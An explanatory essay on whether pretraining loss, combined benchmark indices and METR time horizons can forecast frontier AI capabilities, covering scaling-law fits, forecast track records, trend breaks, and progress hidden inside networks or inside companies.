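# Can Benchmark and Loss Trends Forecast Frontier AI Capabilities if Progress Can Be Hidden?

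## The measures, and two ways progress can be hidden

AI capability forecasting uses measurements of existing AI systems to predict what future systems will be able to do. It focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all of these are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. Researchers compare successive models on a few measures, such as how well a model predicts text, how it scores on standard tests and how long a task it can finish. Some of these measures have followed fairly regular trends for years, so it is natural to extrapolate them.

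Extending a benchmark or loss trend is useful only if the trend tracks the capabilities we want to forecast, and it may not for two reasons. A network may develop most of the internal mechanisms for an ability before any test score changes, and a company may have a stronger model than any it has released. People call progress "hidden" in both cases, but the causes and remedies differ.

### Tokens, training and loss

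A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, such as a program that passes its tests. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software around the model, lets it apply the knowledge.

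Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions over every token in a test text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Raschka explains the error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

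Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two carry the same information, and "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. One can think of perplexity as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The older model GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 nats is a perplexity of about 2.69, and 0.76 is about 2.14.

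A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text and which tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) were used to measure it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of material from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that this lowers the loss per token, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed loss threshold than they are. Loss also leaves out everything that post-training adds, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls "at least half the picture".

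### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another score, to model size, data or computing power. The most common one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

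Hoffmann and colleagues called their test model Chinchilla, and the formula usually goes by that name. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the published constants were inaccurate because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding had made them worse. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

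Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, here about 5.9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to an imaginary successor with ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
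| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size term (A/N^α) | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Data term (B/D^β) | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.05, which is a third of everything that still stood above the floor. (The losses are higher than GPT-3.5's 0.99 because they come from a different text and tokenizer. They say nothing about which model is better.)

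With differences this small, the choice of constants matters a good deal. The original rounded constants are still in use, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and they give Chinchilla a loss of 1.94 instead of 1.97. That 0.03 difference is about 70% of the reduction in loss from the tenfold increase in compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions also got worse the further they were extrapolated, in a test where researchers fitted it to small runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute.

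### Benchmarks, combined indices and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, and a slightly more capable model scores about the same. Near the ceiling, a good model and an excellent one both score close to 100%. According to the research group Epoch AI, models can only be compared while their scores are between these extremes, and scores don't stay in that range for long.

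A combined index is one capability number estimated from many benchmarks. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho, Denain and colleagues. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of slope × (capability − difficulty), and it is 50% when capability equals difficulty. They set the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should then score about 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 93%. The gap is only ten points, despite the large difference in capability, because the curve flattens near 100%, so the index also needs harder benchmarks. Ho and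 colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, while greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. They timed skilled people, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against task length to find where it crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter, so a 50-minute horizon does not mean that a model can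 reliably complete 50-minute tasks.

All of these scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or further training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can already do. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

### Looking inside a network

Scores describe a model's outputs, while other tools measure what happens inside it. An invented example is enough to introduce these tools.

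A small language model learning to write code must learn to close every open bracket. After "max(abs(x", for example, it should go on to produce two closing brackets. Its developers might save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every thousand training steps. As the model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called internal activations. A researcher can collect the activations at many places in many programs, note how many brackets are open at each place, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover that count from the activations alone. If the probe works on new programs, the activations contain information about how many brackets are open.

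The model may not use it. To show that it does, the researcher has to find a circuit, a group of connected parts inside the network that together carry out a computation. For example, one part might mark opening brackets, another might keep count of them, and another might raise the probability of a closing bracket. Researchers usually check a circuit by disabling one of its parts and seeing whether the model's predictions change.

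Suppose that at checkpoint 20 the probe recovers the count almost perfectly, but the model still closes brackets no better than chance. At checkpoint 30, its score jumps. The earlier internal change is hidden progress, meaning change inside a network that contributes to a later ability but does not yet show in the score being tracked. Bracket-closing would be an emergent ability, one whose score stays near chance over a long range of scale or training and then rises sharply. If the internal change reliably comes before the ability across runs, it is a precursor, and the ten checkpoints in between are the lead time. If the same internal signal appears in a run where the model never learns to close brackets, it is a false alarm. This toy example cannot show whether large language models behave this way.

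### Three different forecasts

People who disagree about whether AI progress is predictable often have different predictions in mind.

The loss of the next model is the easiest thing to forecast. The scaling law gives the loss a model of a given size would reach if somebody trained it on a given amount of data. A forecaster must still guess when that will happen and whether better methods will have changed the law's constants by then. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

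Predicting a score on a known test also requires converting loss to score, and that relationship is less regular. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on single tasks may rise, stall or even drop, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They tested the standard method, an S-shaped curve from loss to score, and gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. Their own predictor used only the first fifth of each training run, but it included the loss on individual tokens as well as earlier scores, and its average error was 1.99 points. Averaging the loss evidently loses useful information. The models tested were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the error for a frontier model could be quite different.

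Forecasts of a combined index or a time horizon are also predictions about a measure, and they indicate only indirectly what a model could do in the world. In 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their index's trend of 0.55 units a year to a capability score of around 4.4 by October 2028. Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend the same year and projected a time horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

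The hardest thing to forecast is when a model will first have a specific ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. There may be no test for the ability yet, and therefore no trend to extrapolate. Pachocki's essay illustrates how this differs from forecasting loss. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

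### Two senses of "hidden"

Progress can be hidden inside the network, as with the bracket counter at checkpoint 20. The people who trained the model may not know about it even if they have seen every score, so publishing more scores would not reveal it. Someone would have to examine checkpoints and activations, and know what to look for.

Progress is hidden inside a company when outsiders lack access to a model that the company has trained, and may be using itself, but has not released. The model's abilities may be plain to the staff and show up on every internal test. Anthropic gave outsiders a glimpse of such models in December 2026, when it published its own loss curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), identified three unreleased internal models at the end of the curve, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above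 Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Disclosure can reveal this kind of hidden progress, at least in principle. The two kinds can also occur together, since outside researchers cannot examine the activations of a model they have no access to.

### What rests on the numbers

Many frontier developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to determine which safeguards a model needs, as Kwa and colleagues note. Decisions about release depend on similar evidence. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the coming models by the time anyone first uses them, and also proposes limits on training based partly on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. If a measure detects an ability late,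 the safeguards for that ability will also come late, while false alarms lead developers to hold back models unnecessarily.

People disagree about how far to trust these measures. Some think loss and combined scores change regularly enough to forecast from, even where single tests do not. Others think abilities form inside a network before any score moves, so they show up late in the trends. A more sceptical group thinks no existing score measures capability on a dependable scale, which would leave little to extrapolate. Still others think the main gap is companies' unreleased models, which may be the strongest at any given time.

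## The view that loss and combined scores are regular enough to forecast from

People who hold this view accept that scores on a single test can jump, stall or fall. They trust broader measures, namely loss, combined indices and time horizons, which average over so many skills that a sudden gain in one barely moves the average.

On this view, changes inside a network are unlikely to stay hidden. A half-formed mechanism may be useless for passing a test but still help the model predict a few tokens. If so, the loss falls slightly before any test score changes. A company can still hide its progress, but it can also reveal it by publishing its results. OpenAI did this in part in November 2026, when it released a loss curve that included an internal model.

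### Why better prediction should bring more general ability

The essay that came with OpenAI's curve, dated 22 November, makes the case most directly. Pachocki writes that modern AI's many techniques for particular abilities, which might make it look like ordinary software from a distance, mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler and less interpretable process: training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. On this view, anyone who wants to understand the course of AI should track how fast the compressors improve.

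Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good compression program gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives a token probability p, the ideal code for that token is −log₂ p bits long. The average code length over a text is therefore the loss divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A million tokens of the test text would take up about 1.43 million bits at GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99, and about 1.10 million at a loss of 0.76.

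To save those bits, a model has to find regularities that earlier models missed. Spelling and grammar are the easy ones. Beyond those, a model can better predict the next line of a proof if it can follow the proof, and the output printed under a program if it can work out what the program does. The training text covers most of what people write about, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting it should get better at many things, including some that nobody thought to test.

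Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning developers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team reasoned in much the same way. The team tied the argument to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that favours the shortest programs that reproduce the data seen so far, and preferred loss to task benchmarks as a core metric. There is also some experimental support. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same pretraining loss performed alike on later tests, even when they differed in size and amount of training text.

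The GPT-4.5 team also believed that small improvements in loss can cause disproportionately large changes in behaviour. If so, loss is more important to watch, but behaviour is harder to forecast from it, because a small error in the predicted loss could mean a large error in the predicted behaviour.

### OpenAI's losses and the proposed limits

The table gives the main points on OpenAI's scale, as overfeed.news relays them from the essay. The last two columns follow from the loss.

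| | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 |

The loss in the last row is almost exactly one bit per token, a perplexity of 2. There is no known reason to expect anything special at that value.

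These figures describe the pretrained model alone. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower them.

The loss curve is much less regular than the four rows suggest. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward. Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecaster with only the loss curve would have missed nearly all of that progress, and one who extended the flat stretch would also have missed the fall in 2026.

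Part of the curve's shape may come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer produces longer tokens, the loss per token would rise, and real improvement could look like a plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of some kind. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes OpenAI's admission that its held-out test data is small. Raschka, who takes the curve as evidence that pretraining is not levelling off, would still like it plotted against training compute. That would help, because a curve plotted against dates also depends on how fast a company bought chips.

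Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki urged rival companies to adopt perplexity as a common measure and set shared safety limits, and warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid training breakthroughs as early as 2027. Under the proposal, developers would agree on loss levels that none of them would cross until the monitoring of models had reached set milestones.

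Suppose the agreed level were 0.70. A developer planning a large run would use its scaling law to estimate the final loss, and if the estimate were 0.69, it would either shrink the run or first show that its monitoring was good enough. A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, which is that it would reflect efficiency gains made in pretraining. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

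A limit on loss would still have to be set at the right level. If a dangerous ability appears at a loss of 0.74, a limit of 0.70 is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said when the figures came out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels of loss.

### How Epoch puts models and benchmarks on one scale

OpenAI's curve covers one company's models on one text. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers models from many companies, including pairs of models that never took the same test. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out the formula for a mathematics index of the same type:

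predicted score = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test item's difficulty, and a is the item's slope, which sets how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The S-shaped function σ is called a sigmoid.

For example, suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The sigmoid gives 88% when ability is 2 above difficulty and 27% when it is 1 below, so both scores imply that X's ability is 2. Model Y was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 62%, which implies an ability of 3.5, half a unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Y should therefore score about 97% on the easy benchmark.

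Real scores never agree this neatly, and nobody knows the difficulties in advance. The fitting program starts with a guess for every ability, difficulty and slope, compares the scores these imply with the real ones, and adjusts all the guesses together until the total error stops shrinking. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Epoch has to choose where the scale sits. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, which makes one index point a twentieth of the gap between them.

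The index is less precise than its decimal places suggest. Claude Fable 5, the top public model of June 2026, scores 162.5 in Epoch AI's table, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The score of the previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, is well inside that interval.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR uses the same S-shaped curve, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the chance that a model completes a task as

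p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The data come from about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks. Each model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so that a family of sixteen near-identical tasks doesn't count sixteen times as much as a single distinctive one. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time and measures how much the estimates vary.

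Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, the formula gives it a 91% chance on a 15-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task, 50% at 12 hours and 30% at 48 hours. Its 80% horizon would be about 70 minutes.

The fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a model's occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

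The largest source of error is the choice of tasks, which can shift a result by a factor of two in either direction. Few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. In its January update, METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but these were still only 31 of the 228.

Defenders of the trend can reply that these errors mostly affect the level of the line, not its slope. If METR had overestimated every human working time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic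 error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3. One bias could still affect the slope, because if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times imply. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### The current slopes

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

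Combined scores have followed a remarkably straight line. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 the following August. A straight line through those two points reaches 162.4 on 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out with a score of 162.5. Extending the line would have given a very good forecast ten months ahead, although some of that precision is luck, given an error margin of about three points either way. By early August the line had reached 164.6 and no newer model had beaten Fable 5, but the shortfall was also within the margin.

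*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The table compares this with the doubling times that ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

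| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the change may come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold step. But the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this cannot explain the fast growth since then.

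The trend also covers only certain kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and most of the tasks behind the tenfold figure are of that kind.

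### Forecasts and outcomes

Fitting past data well is easier than forecasting well, so the fairest test of this view is how accurate people's predictions were when they made them in advance.

In February 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, used extrapolation to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that a model must fix. It predicted that at the start of 2026 agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of the bugs and the best agents 87%. In August 2025 the record was about 75%, according to a commenter in the thread started by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The forecast for the best agents was about six points too high, which is respectable for a forecast made eleven months ahead. These scores can't be used to test the 54% forecast, because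 companies elicit their models with care when they report such scores.

Other forecasts were too high by a wider margin. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, put the SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by August, ten points above the actual record. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon could reach 8 hours by the same month. GPT-5, the leading model when it came out that August, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

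A few months later, forecasts seemed to err in the opposite direction. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The leading model's time horizon was then about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra chose a median of 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was released three weeks later, and its time horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66.

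Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. Besides the uncertain 12-hour figure, Cotra cited Opus 4.6's results on the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

On METR's newer tasks, though, the January forecast looks better than its replacement. The November 2026 figure of 27 hours is close to the January median of 24 and well within the January range. Passing 100 hours would take almost two more doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. This comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from the old ones and unreleased models may do better. But if the February estimate of 12 hours and the tenfold annual growth rate were both right, the best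 models should have reached about 74 hours by late November. The two sets of tasks are evidently not on the same scale, and much of February's surprise may have arisen because the older test had few tasks left that were hard for the best models.

### Breaks in the trend

Trends also change slope. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, although the April change came five months before the first reasoning model was released.

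A forecaster in June 2024 who had seen Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 130 and extrapolated the old pace of 6 points a year would have predicted about 142 for June 2026. The actual figure was 162, and OpenAI's o1 had already passed 142 in December 2024, eighteen months early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, from April 2026, tested whether the break was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data set. These ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch then scored each curve on how well it predicted the later data, mainly over the next six months. On three of four measures, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. The best performer used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating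 curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on these problems, and developers have not trained for such conditions. If the 2024 break was mostly a gain on the kinds of task that companies chose to train on, one would not expect to see it on WeirdML. But the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest break could have gone unnoticed.

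There may have been another break since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch's scores for Anthropic's public models fit this fairly well, rising by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5. Yet the trend in the best score from any company stayed steady over the same period, because Anthropic started behind OpenAI and caught up. A frontier trend can therefore look steady while the company that is about to lead it speeds up.

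The assessment surprised even people who expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather keep its AI systems that do research than the best human researchers. The most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

### Exponentials and S-curves

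A trend can also bend downward. Any one technique tends to follow an S-curve, with gains that are slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If a new technique starts to improve quickly whenever an old one levels off, the sum of the S-curves can look like a steady exponential for years. Forecasters cannot tell from the data whether another technique is coming.

Even a single S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential until late in its growth. In the table, both curves start at a horizon of one hour and initially double every 3.6 months, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

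| Months | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 47 | 45 |
| 36 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 48 | 10,321 | 912 |

After 20 months the two curves differ by less than 5%, which is too little to detect when METR's measurements are uncertain by a factor of two. After four years they differ by a factor of 11. Better curve-fitting would not help a forecaster at month 20 tell them apart. The forecaster would need a reason from outside the trend to expect a ceiling, such as a limit on chips, data or tasks to train on.

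One such reason has been partly tested. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base and could not keep multiplying it once it made up a sizable share of their compute. METR's figure for November 2026 is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not yet come, but the prediction also covers 2027.

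### Is an error of pace a small error?

Defenders of this view point out, correctly, that forecasters mostly got the pace wrong and the direction right, but they deserve little credit for the direction because few people had predicted that AI would get worse. A better defence is that the errors went both ways. Forecasts in 2025 were often too fast, the one from January 2026 looked too slow for most of the year, and its replacement now looks too fast. Such errors are easier to handle than a constant bias because a forecaster can allow for them by widening the range.

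An error in the assumed doubling time matters more the further ahead one forecasts. If a forecaster assumes that time horizons double every seven months when they really double every 3.6, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8 after six months, which is within METR's measurement error. After two years it is too low by a factor of nine. At today's pace of doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in September 2027. At the older seven-month pace, it would take until the middle of 2028. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend in 2025, the earliest date in their range for a one-month horizon was late 2028.

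The view holds for forecasting the index or the horizon itself about six months to a year ahead, using a recently fitted trend. It fails for plans that need two or three years' notice, because the trend's slope changed in 2024 and again in 2026, each time by more than measurement error could explain, and nobody had predicted either change from the earlier data.

A new break would also take time to notice. If growth in Epoch's index doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the best model would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, barely outside the error margin for a single model. Forecasters would probably want two or three such models before concluding that growth had sped up, and by then the faster growth would have lasted about half a year.

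## The view that abilities form inside a network before any score moves

Forecasters who trust the trends expect a half-formed mechanism to leave some trace in the loss. Those who disagree think the trace is often too small to measure. They use "hidden" in the first sense, to mean hidden inside the network.

The argument is short:

1. Training changes a network a little at every step, so the parts of a mechanism form gradually.
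2. On some tasks, the score moves only once all the necessary parts are in place.
3. Therefore a flat score does not show that the network is learning nothing.

This conclusion is modest, because a score can also stay flat when the network is learning nothing relevant. Whether the argument matters for frontier models depends on how often the second premise holds for the abilities people care about. Experiments on small networks can at least show whether hidden progress happens. They use tasks with a known exact solution, so researchers can work out which parts a network needs to solve the task and look for them.

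### Three relevant values among thirty

The clearest example is a task called sparse parity, which *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used to study sudden learning. The network receives a random string of, say, 30 values, each +1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions, which are not given to the network. There are 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 possible sets of three positions.

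A nearly correct set does no better than guessing. Suppose the relevant values are those in positions 3, 11 and 20, and a network multiplies the values in positions 3, 11 and 25 instead. Its answer is right whenever the values in positions 20 and 25 are equal, which is half the time. All 4,059 wrong sets score exactly 50%, so accuracy can't be used to tell which of them is closest to the right one. If accuracy were the only guide, a network could find the right set only by luck.

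Barak and colleagues found that their networks did not search for the solution at random. They trained 15 main types of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 values, of which two, three or four were relevant, and every type could solve every version. In most cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. If the networks had been searching at random, a few would have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on a network's starting weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) and very little on which random examples it saw afterwards.

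The gradient explains this, because it determines how far and in which direction each training step pushes each weight. For example, an artificial neuron might add up all its inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. When the sum is positive, the push on an input's weight is proportional to the correct answer times that input. If the correct answer is the product of k relevant inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplying it by one of them cancels that input, because +1 and −1 both square to 1, and leaves the product of the other k − 1. Multiplying it by an irrelevant input gives a product of k + 1 inputs.

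Averaged over many examples, these products are close to zero but not exactly zero, because the neuron is active only when most inputs are +1. A product of fewer inputs is more strongly correlated with that majority, so relevant weights get a slightly larger average push than irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, after Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks functions into simple components.

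The full version of *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* proves that when k of n inputs are relevant, the average push on a relevant weight is (n − k)/(k − 1) times the push on an irrelevant one. For 31 inputs with four relevant, that is 27/3, or nine times. Both average pushes are tiny, about 0.0025 and 0.0003, whereas a single example pushes a weight by −1, 0 or +1. Averaging over roughly 80,000 examples reduces the random noise to the size of the average push on a relevant weight. The formula applies only when k is even and n is odd, so the evidence for three relevant inputs among thirty is experimental.

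Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network to see why the error stays at chance while the weights on the relevant inputs grow. The network divides the inputs into groups with one relevant input in each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums together. Suppose there are three groups of 100 inputs and every weight starts at 1. Training increases each relevant weight at a rate set by the product of the other two, so the weights grow faster as they get larger. The table shows these weights during training, with time given as a share of what the network needs to reach zero error.

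| Time elapsed | Weight on each relevant input | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 49.8% |
| 75% | 4 | 48.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 95% | 20 | 6% |
| 97% | 30 | 0.4% |

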